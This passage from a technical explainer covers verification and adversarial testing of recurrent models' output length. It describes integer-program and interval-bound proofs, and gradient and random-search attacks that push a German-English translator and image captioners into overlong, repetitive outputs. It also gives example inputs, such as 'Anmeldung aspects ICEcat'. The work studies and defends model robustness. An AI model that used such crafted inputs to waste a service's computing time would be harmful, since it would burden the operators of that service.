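If b could be a fraction, the same constraints would describe the triangle that Qin and colleagues used in their proofs. With z = 0 and b = 0.5, for example, a could be as high as 0.5, although the true output is 0. Forcing b to be a whole number removes this error but makes the problem much harder to solve.

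Wang and colleagues compute the limits l and u with interval arithmetic, citing work on feed-forward networks in *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues, 2017). The lower limit is the bias plus the sum of each positive weight times the smallest possible value of its input and each negative weight times the largest. For example, if z = 2p − q, and p and q both lie between 0 and 1, then z must lie between −1 and 2.

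Greedy decoding was the part that earlier encodings did not cover. At each step, the program has to identify the token with the highest logit. Wang and colleagues introduce a variable M for the highest logit and, for each token y, a variable c_y that must be 0 or 1. The constraints are

- M ≥ o_y for every token y,
- M ≤ o_y + (U − l_y)(1 − c_y) for every token y, and
- the c_y add up to 1.

Here l_y is the lower limit on the logit o_y, and U is the largest upper limit on any logit.

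Suppose "1" has a logit of 3.2, "7" has 2.5 and the end token has 4.0, and that every logit lies between −5 and 5. If c is 1 for the end token, M must be at most 4.0 and at least 4.0, so it equals 4.0. The constraints for the other two tokens only require M to be at most 13.2 and 12.5, so they have no effect. If c were 1 for "1" instead, M would have to be at most 3.2 and at least 4.0, which is impossible. The variables therefore form a one-hot code, a list of zeros with a single 1 at the chosen token. If two tokens tie for the highest logit, the program allows either.

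The next input to the decoder is the sum, over all tokens y, of c_y times the embedding of y. Since every c_y except one is 0, this sum is the embedding of the chosen token. It is linear in the c_y values because the embeddings are fixed. If the first number in the embeddings is 0.9 for "1", 0.1 for "7" and −0.8 for the end token, choosing the end token makes the first number of the next input −0.8.

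To cover a caption of several tokens, the program contains K copies of the decoder, each taking its hidden state and input from the copy before it. An image with two digits needs K = 3, one copy for each digit and one for the end token, and an image with three digits needs K = 4. With K = 4, the decoder's 32 hidden units may need up to 128 binary variables, and choosing among ten digits and an end token four times adds another 44. The encoder's ReLUs add more.

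This encoding is exact only if every operation in the model is linear or a ReLU. The photograph captioner in the same paper uses smooth activation functions instead of ReLUs in its decoder, so these constraints could not reproduce it exactly.

### What the sign of the maximum proves

The solver's task is to find the largest possible value of m(x), the smallest margin by which the best ordinary token beats the end token. Written out, it is

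max over x in S of min over t = 1, …, K of (highest oₜ[z] among the other tokens z − oₜ[end]).

The program encodes the inner minimum and the highest logit with further constraints like the ones for M above.

For the three images in the table, m(x) is −0.8, −1.0 and 0.6. These numbers come from the differences that the attack uses, with the sign reversed. The attack adds these differences so that every step where the model might stop can contribute to the gradient. The verifier takes the smallest margin because its sign alone determines whether the output continues.

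A positive maximum therefore yields a counterexample, and a negative maximum proves the specification at that test input. The program continues through all K steps even if the end token scores highest at an earlier step, but this doesn't affect the conclusion because one negative margin already makes m(x) negative.

Unlike the relaxation that Qin and colleagues used, this program has constraints that match the model exactly, so only rounding errors in the solver can cause a false alarm.

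### How the solver reaches a proof

The simplest way to solve the program would be to try every combination of zeros and ones. Each combination leaves a problem with only linear constraints, which is easy to solve. But 128 variables have about 3.4 × 10³⁸ combinations, so solvers use branch and bound, which tries to rule out large groups of combinations at once.

The toy network from the discussion of Qin and colleagues shows how this works. Its output is y = max(0, x) − max(0, 2x − 1), and the relaxation gave an upper limit of 0.75, too high to prove that y ≤ 0.6. A solver can split the problem according to whether the first ReLU is on or off. If it is off, x is at most 0 and y cannot be above 0. If it is on, its output is exactly x and y cannot be above 0.5. Both limits are below 0.6, so this one split proves the specification without splitting on the second ReLU.

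It matters which unit the solver splits. Splitting on the second ReLU first would have left the upper limit at 0.75 in both halves, because the error came from the first ReLU. In a large program, many such splits can multiply the cases without settling any of them.

Since there are finitely many combinations, the search must eventually end, which makes the method complete.

### Thirty minutes per image

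Wang and colleagues gave the solver 30 minutes for each image. The specification required the caption to be no longer than the correct one. At small radii, the solver proved this for images in the dataset. At large radii, they found counterexamples. In between, the solver often ran out of time, leaving the status of a large proportion of images unknown. Their text gives no percentages for the three outcomes.

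Where the attack failed but a proof exists, the proof shows that there was no overlong caption to find. For the undecided images, it is still unknown whether one exists, because when the 30 minutes run out, the solver has found no counterexample and its upper limit on m(x) is still above zero.

Larger radii take longer partly because they leave more ReLUs undetermined. Suppose a unit in the first layer adds up 25 pixels with weights of 0.2 or −0.2, and its value on the original image is 0.3. Changing every pixel by up to δ moves this value by at most 5δ. At a radius of 0.01, the value stays between 0.25 and 0.35, so the ReLU is always on and the solver doesn't need to split it into cases. At 0.1, the value can lie anywhere from −0.2 to 0.8, so the ReLU can be on or off. The ranges usually widen further in later layers, which also makes the upper limits less precise.

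The tokens cause a separate difficulty. In a worked example, Wang and colleagues bound each number in the decoder's next input by its smallest and largest values across the whole vocabulary. With the embeddings above, these bounds let the first number range from −0.8 to 0.9, even if the perturbation set is too small to change the chosen token. The bounds at the second step therefore start out wide at every radius, and the solver must do further work to rule out the other tokens.

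The attack and the verifier also used different length limits. A successful attack had to produce a caption longer than the model's original one, while the verifier's limit was the length of the correct caption. If the model reads 0, 7, 4 as 0, 7, an altered image that makes it output all three digits counts as a successful attack but does not violate the verifier's specification. If the model adds a digit to an unaltered image's caption, it violates the specification without any attack. The two limits are the same whenever the original caption has the right number of digits, so if the 91.2% accuracy refers to whole captions, they can differ on at most 8.8% of test images. Still, the results of the two experiments cannot simply be put into the inequality between verified, true and adversarial accuracy.

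More time could only reduce the number of undecided images, but nobody can tell in advance by how much. Running 100 images at six radii for 30 minutes each would also take 300 hours on one machine if every run reached the limit. In the 2025 verification competition, Kaulen and colleagues capped the combined time limits of each benchmark at six hours, enough for 12 such runs.

Better methods can help more than extra time. According to its developers, the tool that won the competition still uses integer programming for smaller networks, but it first computes tighter limits on the values entering each unit. They also report that a new way of discarding cases cut total running time by more than half on one kind of problem. Another entrant, NNV, first searches for counterexamples by running the network on a fixed number of samples. If it finds none, it tries a coarse approximation, then a tighter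 one, and uses exact analysis, which takes more computation, only if those fail.

A verifier can also avoid copying the whole network for every step. *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference* (2020) looks for an invariant, a condition on the recurrent units that holds at every step. For example, the invariant may bound a unit's value at step t by a constant times t. Finding the constants can still require solving integer programs, but each covers a single layer, and solving them was never the bottleneck in the paper's experiments. An invariant that is too weak to prove the specification needs strengthening. For a captioner, the invariant would also have to account for the tokens that the decoder feeds back to itself.

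The undecided images make it hard to judge a verifier, because a timeout on a true specification looks the same as a timeout on a false one. Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* that existing benchmarks lack known correct answers, which prevents exact scoring. They propose generating test cases that are provably robust, so that whenever a verifier times out on one, it has failed to prove a specification it should have been able to prove.

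## Translation and photograph captioning, where only the attack can be run

Besides the digit captioner, Wang and colleagues attacked two much larger models, a German-to-English translator and a photograph captioner. They had no verifier for either, so they could not determine whether a failed attack meant that no counterexample existed. Both models are recurrent networks of a type that transformers have since largely replaced, and the experiments are now of interest mainly for how their results should be interpreted.

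The translator has four layers of 1,024 LSTM units, which are recurrent units with gates that control what information they keep, whereas the digit captioner had 32 hidden units. Translations were limited to 50 tokens during training. Wang and colleagues took 100 German sentences of up to 78 tokens, and the model translated each in 75 tokens or fewer. Its nominal termination accuracy on these sentences is therefore 100% for a limit of 100 tokens.

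### Replacing a share of the tokens

For the translator, δ is the share of a sentence's tokens that an attacker may replace. Wang and colleagues used δ = 0.3, 0.5 and 1. The perturbation set for a larger δ contains the set for a smaller one, so a counterexample at δ = 0.3 is also a counterexample at 0.5 and 1.

At δ = 1, the perturbation set depends only on the number of tokens in the original sentence, so a counterexample for one test sentence also refutes the specification for any other of the same length.

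Most members of these sets are not German. In one example, the attack turned a sentence about handing a weapon through a fence into a string that begins "Die namen name descri und ames", and the translation was little more than the word "names" repeated. Nobody would type this by accident, but someone could submit it deliberately to waste a translation service's computing time, which is one of the risks Wang and colleagues had in mind.

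### Taking gradient steps on words

Gradient steps need a continuous quantity to change, such as the brightness of a pixel. Tokens are discrete, so "Zaun" (fence) can't be moved slightly toward "Hund" (dog). Wang and colleagues therefore used the Gumbel-softmax relaxation, which Jang, Gu and Poole developed in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* (2016) for training networks that make discrete choices internally.

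For each position it may change, the attack keeps a score for every token in the vocabulary. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities p. One way to draw a token with these probabilities is to add a random number g to each log p and take the token with the highest sum. Each g is −log(−log u), where u is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Taking the highest sum is a jump from one token to another, so no useful gradient passes through it. The relaxation replaces it with a weight for every token:

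x̃ᵢ = exp((gᵢ + log pᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp((gⱼ + log pⱼ)/τ).

The number τ is called the temperature. The table works through one draw with invented probabilities and only three tokens.

| | Zaun (fence) | Hund (dog) | Haus (house) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability p | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| log p | −0.51 | −1.20 | −2.30 |
| Random number g | 0.20 | 1.40 | −0.30 |
| Sum | −0.31 | 0.20 | −2.60 |
| Weight at τ = 1 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.04 |
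| Weight at τ = 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.00 |

A real draw would pick "Hund", but the relaxed version gives the translator a mixture of the three embeddings in these proportions. The weights change smoothly with the scores, so the attack can compute how to adjust the scores to make the end token less likely. It uses the same substitute for output length as on the digit captioner.

At a high temperature the mixture resembles no token. Lowering the temperature brings it close to a real token but makes the gradients vary much more from one draw to the next. Jang and colleagues start with a high temperature and lower it gradually, while Wang and colleagues do not state what temperature they use.

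After 800 gradient steps, the attack samples a real token for each position from the final probabilities. A long translation counts as a counterexample only if it comes from these real tokens, because a mixture of tokens is not a sentence.

This last draw can lose much of what the gradient steps gained. Wang and colleagues start with a score of 1 for the original token and −1 for every other. Because the translator has 36,548 tokens, the small probabilities of the others add up, and the original starts with a probability of only about 0.02%. The optimiser, Adam, normally changes a score by at most about the learning rate at each step, which at their initial rate of 0.005 adds up to about 4 over 800 steps. Even if the attack raised one replacement's score from −1 to 3 and lowered every other score by 4, the final draw would pick that replacement only about 8% of the time. So unless the code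 differed from the description, many of the sentences the attack finally tested contained tokens it had not singled out.

Jang and colleagues also describe a variant that runs the model on the real token and uses the mixture only to compute the gradient. An attack using this variant would test an actual sentence at every step.

### A million random translations

For comparison, Wang and colleagues ran a random search. In each attempt, they filled random positions with random tokens and translated the result. They made 10,000 attempts for each of the 100 sentences, or a million translations at each δ.

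| δ | Translations longer than 100 tokens | Share of the million | Possible adversarial termination accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 79 | 0.0079% | 21% to 99% |
| 0.5 | 11 | 0.0011% | 89% to 99% |
| 1 | 3 | 0.0003% | 97% to 99% |

The longest translation had 312 tokens, while the original sentence had only six. Each of these long translations is a counterexample to a limit of 100 tokens.

The last column is a range because the paper does not report how many sentences the 79 long translations came from. Adversarial termination accuracy is 99% if they all came from one sentence, since the search then found no counterexample for the other 99, and 21% if they came from 79 different sentences. If every sentence were equally prone to long translations, 10,000 attempts would produce at least one for about 55% of the sentences, so the accuracy would be near 45%.

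*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) explains why success on one attempt cannot be compared with success on at least one of many. If a single attempt has a 1% chance of success, there is a 98% chance that at least one of 392 attempts succeeds. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) advises researchers to report an attack's success for each test input.

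The number of long translations found falls as δ grows, although the specification becomes stricter. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the smaller search space at low δ, where a random attempt is more likely to succeed. The counts therefore measure how common long translations are among random members of the set, and do not reliably show whether one exists.

Since the sets are nested, the 79 counterexamples from δ = 0.3 also count at δ = 1. Pooling all three searches widens the possible range at δ = 1 from 97–99% to 7–99%. *New CleverHans Feature* (2018) describes pooling different attacks in a similar way, by keeping the best result for each test input. In its made-up example, two attacks each succeed on half the inputs and together succeed on all of them, which comparing their averages would not show.

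### Whether the gradient attack was a thousand times better

At δ = 1, about 10% of the gradient attacks produced translations longer than 100 tokens. The longest had 575 tokens and came from a three-token input. Many of the long translations end by repeating one or a few words. For example, the input "Anmeldung aspects ICEcat" made the model write "ICEcat" hundreds of times.

Wang and colleagues describe this rate as 1,000 times that of random search. That fits random search at δ = 0.3, which succeeded 79 times in a million, because 10% is about 1,270 times that rate. At δ = 1, random search succeeded three times in a million, so the ratio is about 33,000.

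Neither ratio shows how many more sentences the gradient attack refuted than random search. If the gradient attack ran equally often on every sentence, a 10% success rate means it succeeded on at least ten of the 100. Random search at δ = 1 succeeded on at most three. The gradient attack therefore refuted more sentences than random search did at δ = 1, but possibly only a little over three times as many. Random search at δ = 0.3 could even have refuted more sentences than the gradient attack, since its 79 long translations may have come from as many as 79 sentences.

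A random attempt runs the translator once, while a gradient attempt takes 800 steps, each of which runs the translator and then computes a gradient. Dividing the 10% success rate by 800 gives about 125 successes per million steps. This is about 40 times the rate of random search at δ = 1, but only 1.6 times its rate at δ = 0.3, and neither ratio counts the extra computation for the gradients.

The gradient attack did worse at lower δ, though the text gives no percentages. One likely reason is that it chose which positions to change at random before taking any gradient steps. In a ten-token sentence at δ = 0.3, a run searches only one of the 120 possible sets of three positions. At δ = 1 it can change every position, so the random choice has no effect.

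For δ = 1 and a limit of 100 tokens, adversarial termination accuracy is thus at most about 90%. Without proofs, the true value could be anywhere from 0% to that upper bound.

### Attacking the embeddings directly

To find out what limited the gradient attack, Wang and colleagues ran a version that could replace the embeddings at the selected positions with any vectors, even ones that matched no real token. This version made the translator output more than 500 tokens every time.

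The result rules out some explanations for why the attack is weaker on real tokens. Gradients pass through the translator, the substitute objective leads to long outputs, and the decoder can run on for 500 tokens from every sentence Wang and colleagues tested. They conclude that the discrete input space is the bottleneck.

Sentences with very long translations may exist for most of the test inputs, but the relaxation and final draw fail to find them. Or such sentences may be rare, because the 36,548 real embeddings are isolated points in a space of 1,024 dimensions and few of them lie in regions that produce long translations. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these possibilities, and none of its vectors is a counterexample to the original specification unless it matches a real token.

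A verifier might simplify its task by letting the embeddings take any value, as the competition benchmark mentioned earlier did within a box around rewordings of a sentence. For the translator, no proof could succeed with unrestricted vectors, because the specification is false for them. A proof would have to use the fact that inputs are real tokens, or at least confine the vectors much more tightly.

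### One long caption from 500 photographs

The photograph captioner, Show-and-Tell, combines the standard image network Inception-v3 with an LSTM decoder. It was trained on MSCOCO captions of at most 20 words. Wang and colleagues attacked 500 photographs at a radius of 0.5. Pixel values ran from −1 to 1, so the attack could change each pixel by up to a quarter of the full range, which can be plainly visible.

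The gradient attack found one photograph whose altered version received a 25-word caption. Neither it nor random search found any other caption longer than 20 words. Unlike the translation counts, this result is per test input and uses one fixed limit, so it gives an adversarial termination accuracy of 499 out of 500, or 99.8%. Because the 500 photographs are a sample, the estimate for the wider collection is a range: the same attack would probably find no counterexample for between 98.9% and almost 100% of the photographs.

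As with the digit captioner, the low success rate could mean that the model is robust or that the attack is weak. Wang and colleagues attribute the low rate to the model's strong bias in its captions and to saturated gates in the LSTM.

A bias towards short captions would be a reason to think the model is robust. Saturation is harder to interpret. An LSTM gate is a sigmoid, a curve that rises from 0 to 1 and flattens at both ends. Its slope is 0.25 at an input of 0 but only about 0.0025 at an input of 6. A gate on a flat part of the curve hardly responds to small changes, which makes the model more stable. It also passes on only a hundredth as much of the gradient, so an attack may miss a larger change that would move the gate and lengthen the caption. Carlini and colleagues warn of this problem, known as gradient masking, in which gradient attacks fail although there are as many counterexamples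 as before. Wang and colleagues don't report gate measurements that would show which effect was more important.

They also cite Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Attacking Visual Language Grounding with Adversarial Examples*, as having found that the model can produce only relevant captions learned from its training data. Chen and colleagues assumed this without testing it. They gave it as their reason for choosing target captions that the model had already written for other photographs, so that it would be able to produce every target.

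The tests they did run suggest that the attack was weak. They altered 1,000 photographs and made a public version of Show-and-Tell, from the same online collection, produce exactly the target caption for 95.8% of them, so saturated gates evidently did not stop them from using gradients to steer the captions. The average change had a Euclidean length of 2.2. For a 299 by 299 colour image, the input size for Inception-v3, a radius of 0.5 allows a Euclidean length of up to 259, although the two measures are not interchangeable because a Euclidean change can be concentrated in a few pixels.

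Their experiments also show that an attack's success depends heavily on its objective. Two attacks designed for image classifiers always fooled the image network on its own, but changed the caption in the intended way in only 34.5% and 22.4% of cases, even under a more lenient criterion. Anyone who tried only those two would have thought the captioner much more robust than it was.

However, the target captions were ordinary, whereas a 21-word caption would be longer than any in the training data. Another difference that may matter is that Chen and colleagues knew the whole target caption in advance and fed its words to the decoder while computing gradients. An attack on length has no such target and must keep working whenever the model's output words change. Using an overlong caption as the target would have combined the two approaches. This would have produced a counterexample if it worked,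 but a failure would have left open whether one exists.

### Later evidence from other captioners

Other photograph captioners were easily made to produce longer captions. In *NICGSlowDown*, Chen, Song and colleagues (2022) attacked four, two with LSTM decoders and two with simpler recurrent decoders. Their objective lowers the end token's logit, as before, and also lowers the logits of the words that the model currently chooses. Changing those words changes the inputs to later steps, which can make the end token easier to avoid.

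The average number of decoder steps rose by 115% to 380% with limits on the change to each pixel, and by 409% to 484% with limits on the Euclidean length of the change. The longest training caption had 53 tokens, and the researchers stopped every output at 60. If a typical caption took ten steps, an increase of 484% would bring it to 58, close to that cap. The average per-pixel changes were equivalent to between 0.04 and 0.08 on the scale that Wang and colleagues used, far below their radius of 0.5.

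These results make it less plausible that LSTM decoders are robust in general. They don't settle whether Show-and-Tell is robust, because it was not among the four models tested. Unlike Show-and-Tell, those four used attention, which lets the decoder draw on different parts of the image at each step. The experiments also did not include the earlier attack, so it is unclear whether the new objective or the choice of models made the difference. The increases are averages, so they do not show how many photographs exceeded any given limit.

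Wang and colleagues ran their integer program only on the digit captioner. The program cannot handle the smooth functions in Show-and-Tell and the translator. In the translator, just encoding the choice of ten input tokens would also take about 365,000 binary variables, compared with 44 for all the token choices in a four-step digit caption. For 499 of the 500 photographs, there is therefore neither a counterexample nor a proof.

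## Termination accuracy of models trained to be verifiable

Wang and colleagues trained their digit captioner in the ordinary way and then tried to verify it. An alternative is to pick a fast, crude verifier first and train the model until that verifier succeeds on it. Dathathri did this for several recurrent models in his doctoral thesis, *Scalable Synthesis and Verification* (2020). He did the work with Welbl, Dvijotham and others, who also wrote it up as *Scalable Neural Learning for Verifiable Consistency with Temporal Specifications*.

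One of the models captions the same strips of one to three handwritten digits. Its specification, which Wang and colleagues also used for their integer program, is that a caption must contain no more digits than the image does, so K is 3 for an image of two digits.

### Passing intervals through the layers

The crude verifier is interval bound propagation. It applies the interval arithmetic that Wang and colleagues used to bound the input to each ReLU, but carries the lower and upper bounds through to the logits and never splits the problem into cases.

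It is convenient to describe each interval by its centre c and its radius r. If a layer computes z = Wh + b from the values h of the layer before, then

centre of z = Wc + b and radius of z = |W|r,

where |W| is W with the minus signs removed. In the earlier example of z = 2p − q, with p and q between 0 and 1, the centre is 0.5 and the radius is 2 × 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.5, which gives the same range of −1 to 2.

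An activation function that never decreases, such as a ReLU or a sigmoid, is even easier, because its smallest and largest outputs come from the two ends of the interval. A sigmoid turns the interval from −1 to 2 into one from 0.27 to 0.88. The calculation can therefore handle the smooth functions that kept the integer program from working on larger captioners. It takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

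The limits are sound, but interval bound propagation adds radii even where the real effects cancel, as in the earlier example of x − x. Suppose a network copies its input x into two units and uses them to compute 0.5 + x − x, which is always 0.5. For x between −0.4 and 0.4, interval bound propagation gives a centre of 0.5 and a radius of 0.8, so the lower limit is −0.3. If this output were the end token's lead (its logit minus the highest logit among the other tokens), the model would stop on every input, but the verifier would produce neither a proof nor a counterexample.

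Methods that bound each unit by a linear function of the input, instead of by two constants, would return exactly 0.5 because they account for both units carrying the same x, but they need more computation.

### Repeating the calculation at every step

A recurrent model applies the same weights at each step, so the verifier feeds the intervals from one step into the next. The resulting bounds are sometimes exact. *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference* describes a toy network with a single recurrent unit, which adds each new input to its stored value and replaces a negative total with zero. If the inputs lie between −3 and 3, the intervals give an upper bound of 3 after one step and 15 after five. These bounds are exact because the unit reaches them when every input is 3.

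The looseness of the limits can also compound from step to step. For example, if the values of two hidden units are plotted as a point on a plane, and each step rotates the point by 45 degrees, it returns to where it started after eight steps. But each rotation multiplies the radius of both intervals by √2, so the limits end up 16 times too wide.

Dathathri's captioner uses gated recurrent units (GRUs), which multiply a stored value by a gate that sets how much of it to keep. To bound this product, the verifier multiplies each end of the gate's interval by each end of the value's interval and keeps the smallest and largest of the four results. For example, a gate between 0.2 and 0.6 and a value between −1 and 2 give a product between −0.6 and 1.2.

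The verifier needs a separate rule for the tokens that the decoder feeds back to itself. Suppose at some step the logit of "1" lies between 2.0 and 3.0, that of "7" between 2.5 and 4.0, and that of the end token between −1.0 and 1.0. The end token cannot have the highest logit, because its upper limit is below the lower limit of "7". Either digit could, so the verifier must allow for both.

In the earlier example of token embeddings, the first number was 0.9 for "1" and 0.1 for "7", so the decoder's next input starts with one of these two numbers. A verifier that treats "1" and "7" as separate on/off switches would get an interval from 0 to 1.0, because it also allows both to be on or both to be off. Taking the smallest and largest numbers among the possible tokens gives a tighter interval, from 0.1 to 0.9. Dathathri uses this rule for words in the input of a language model. If only one token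 can be chosen, the next embedding is known exactly, and any remaining uncertainty in the next step comes from the hidden state.

### When different images stop at different steps

Finding one step at which the end token scores highest on every altered image is enough for a proof. The specification is weaker, since the model may stop at a different step for each altered image. Here are invented values for the end token's lead on two altered versions of an image of a 6 and a 1.

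| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Highest lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A, captioned "6" | −4.0 | 0.7 | −1.2 | 0.7 |
| Version B, captioned "6, 1" | −5.0 | −2.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Lower of the two leads | −5.0 | −2.0 | −1.2 | |

Both captions end within three steps, so the specification is true for these two images. But the end token does not lead on both images at any single step. At step 2, version B continues. At step 3, version A has already stopped, but the verifier keeps running the decoder and counts the fact that another token leads, even though this has no effect on the caption.

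In symbols, with gₜ(x) for the end token's lead at step t on input x,

maxₜ minₓ gₜ(x) ≤ minₓ maxₜ gₜ(x).

The specification holds when the right-hand side is above zero, but Dathathri's verifier computes a lower limit on the left-hand side. In the table, the left-hand side is −1.2 and the right-hand side is 0.7, so the proof fails even though the specification holds and every number is exact. This loss comes from the order of "for every image" and "there is a step", so tighter intervals cannot remove it. A verifier could avoid it by splitting the perturbation set, for example into images that have stopped by step 2 and images that have not, and requiring only the second group to stop at step 3.

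### Training on the lower limit

Write B for the best lower limit on the end token's lead that the verifier finds at any permitted step. If B is above zero, the specification is proved. Dathathri trains the network to minimise

task loss − λ min(B, τ),

where the task loss measures errors in the captions, λ sets the weight of the specification, and τ is a small positive target. Once B reaches τ, raising it further brings no benefit, and training concentrates on the captions.

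The example of 0.5 + x − x shows why this can help. Suppose the network multiplies x by a weight a when copying it into the two units. The output is 0.5 + ax − ax, which is still 0.5 for every a, but the lower limit is now 0.5 − 0.8a. With a = 1 the limit is −0.3, and with a = 0.5 it is 0.1. Ordinary training doesn't favor either value because the output is the same, but training on the limit lowers a until the proof succeeds.

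*On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018) had shown this for image classifiers. Interval bounds can be loose on a network trained without regard to them, but with a suitable loss and training schedule, the network adapts until they are tight. Training on the bounds can also change the network's behavior so that it meets a specification it would otherwise violate.

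During training, Dathathri replaces choosing the highest logit, which gives no useful gradient, with a low-temperature softmax. The final proofs use the exact highest-logit rule, so they apply to greedy decoding. He also starts training with a small part of the perturbation set and widens it gradually, because a network trains badly if it has to satisfy the full specification from the start.

### Captioners trained in three ways

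Dathathri compares training on the limit with ordinary training and with adversarial training, which trains the model on altered images found by an attack. The adversarial figures come from Wang and colleagues' attack, run for 10,000 steps. Pixel values range from 0 to 1 here, so a radius of 0.1 equals 0.2 on Wang and colleagues' scale. Token accuracy is the percentage of correct tokens, including the end token, on unaltered images. The undecided share is the difference between the two termination accuracies.

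| Radius | Training | Token accuracy | Verified termination accuracy | Adversarial termination accuracy | Undecided share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | On the limit | 94.9% | 98.3% | 100% | 1.7% |
| 0.1 | Adversarial | 94.1% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | Ordinary | 95.9% | 0% | 33.5% | 33.5% |
| 0.2 | On the limit | 94.5% | 98.7% | 100% | 1.3% |
| 0.2 | Adversarial | 93.3% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
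| 0.2 | Ordinary | 95.9% | 0% | 20.9% | 20.9% |
| 0.3 | On the limit | 94.4% | 98.7% | 100% | 1.3% |
| 0.3 | Adversarial | 90.0% | 0% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| 0.3 | Ordinary | 95.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | On the limit | 94.1% | 99.0% | 100% | 1.0% |
| 0.5 | Adversarial | 75.6% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | Ordinary | 95.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

At a radius of 0.1, the attack found no counterexample against either the model trained on the limit or the adversarially trained one, so the two would look equal if tested only with the attack. The true share of images on which the model meets the specification is between 98.3% and 100% for the model trained on the limit, but could be anywhere from 0% to 100% for the adversarially trained one. The adversarially trained model may be just as safe, but interval bound propagation cannot prove it for any image.

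A narrow gap does not by itself show that a model meets the specification. The ordinary model has no undecided images at a radius of 0.3 because the attack found a counterexample for every image.

The verified share of the models trained on the limit rises with the radius, from 98.3% to 99.0%. A single model's verified share cannot rise with the radius, so the rows must describe separately trained models, each with its own radius.

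The table's comparison with adversarial training is complicated by a difference in network architecture. Dathathri found adversarial training difficult with GRUs, which he attributes to their sigmoid and tanh functions, so he used a simpler recurrent network with ReLUs for that baseline. The different network may account for some of the drop in token accuracy, to 75.6% at the largest radius.

He also trained the ReLU captioner of Wang and colleagues on the limit, at a radius of 0.3, and compared the results with those of their integer program. With 30 minutes per image, the integer program proved the specification for 83% of images at a radius of 0.002 and for none at 0.02. Interval bound propagation proved it for 99.0% of images at 0.002, 98.95% at 0.02 and 94.3% at 0.3.

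The integer program ran on the ordinarily trained model and the intervals ran on the model trained for them, so this difference is not evidence that intervals are the stronger verifier. Given enough time, the integer program could prove everything the intervals can about the same ReLU model, because its constraints match the model exactly. Running both verifiers on both models would have shown how much of the improvement came from training.

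### Captions that are too short

The captioner described earlier that writes only empty captions has a verified termination accuracy of 100% at every radius, and so does one that reads the first digit and then stops. Termination accuracy therefore means little without a measure of how well the model performs the task.

Token accuracy reveals the failures of both these models, though less sharply than one might expect. If images with one, two and three digits are equally common and tokens are scored position by position, a model that emits only end tokens gets one token in three right, because only the last token in each caption should be an end token. A model that reads the first digit and then emits end tokens gets two in three. The captioners trained on the limit scored at least 94.1%, so they cannot be doing either on most unaltered images. However, with an average of three tokens per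 caption, a token accuracy of 94.1% still allows errors in up to about 18% of captions.

The table doesn't measure whether captions of *altered* images are correct. At a radius of 0.5, many of them must be wrong. Every pixel can move to 0.5, so the same plain grey image belongs to the perturbation set of every test image. Its caption has to satisfy the specification for images with one digit, so it can contain at most one digit. That caption counts as a success even when the original image had three digits. Dathathri observes that the model handles large perturbations in this way.

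The proofs at that radius also imply that, on the grey image, the model keeps choosing the end token for several steps after its caption is over. When the model captions a two-digit image correctly, it chooses the end token only at step 3, so the proof has to use step 3, and the model must choose the end token there on the grey image too. The same holds at step 2 for one-digit images and step 4 for three-digit images. In effect, training has taught the decoder to get around the mismatch between stopping steps described above.

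A classifier cannot meet its specification this way. Dathathri points out that at large radii the specifications for images with different labels contradict each other. Once the grey image belongs to every set, at most a tenth of images could keep the right label if there are ten equally common labels. The captioner would face a similar conflict if its specification required the exact number of digits, because the grey image has only one caption length and at most about a third of the test images could share it. The 99.0% at a radius of 0.5 is therefore correct for overlong captions, but it is that high in large part because the specification allows short ones.

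### The price of a quick proof

Measured by token accuracy, training on the limit cost the captioner between 1.0 and 1.8 percentage points. Dathathri's language model paid more.

That model, a small GRU network trained on Shakespeare, continues a seven-word opening such as "Our lord yielded and their king left" with ten more tokens. The specification is that none of the 100 most common tokens appears twice in a row. Repetition of this sort filled many of the overlong translations that Wang and colleagues found, though the specification itself isn't about termination. There are only about 25.8 million permitted openings, so Dathathri could run the model on all of them and establish whether the specification holds, which is usually unknown.

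He measured language quality by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between, so lower is better.

| Training | Perplexity | Openings that led to a repetition | Checking the specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 153.6 | About 17.9 million | Running every opening |
| Penalty on randomly sampled openings | 174.9 | 0 | Running every opening |
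| On the limit | 228.9 | 0 | Intervals, at the cost of about two runs |

The ordinary model broke the specification on about 70% of openings. Penalising repetitions on random openings removed them all but raised perplexity by 14%. Training on the limit also removed them all but raised perplexity by 49%.

Both of the specially trained models meet the specification, and trying every opening is as valid a proof as any other. Accepting the additional perplexity only made the proof faster. The interval proof took less than 0.4 seconds, and the exhaustive search took more than 50 minutes. For 25.8 million openings, waiting 50 minutes seems much better than accepting higher perplexity. That changes as the set grows, because each additional word that can vary multiplies the number of openings, while the interval proof takes the same amount of time.

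Training for verifiability reduced performance much less in another of Dathathri's experiments, in which a simulated cleaning robot must visit a charging point at regular intervals. The average reward fell by about 1%, from 12.85 to 12.71. Neither these robots nor the ordinarily trained ones broke the specification in a million random runs. At the largest radius tested, however, the verifier proved the specification for all of the starting areas with the robots trained for verifiability and for only 15.8% with the ordinarily trained ones. To reach even 15.8%, the verifier had to cut each starting area into a hundred smaller squares and bound each one separately.

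The share of examples that such training makes provable also varies widely. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions* (2019) trained text classifiers to withstand swapped synonyms and altered characters, and reported much higher verified accuracy with little loss of ordinary accuracy. *Towards Verified Robustness under Text Deletion Interventions* used a specification that required a model to be sensitive to the deletion of words from its input. On SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs for testing reasoning about language, training on interval bounds raised the share of proven examples from 2.8% to 18.4%.

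### Recurrent models that somebody else has trained

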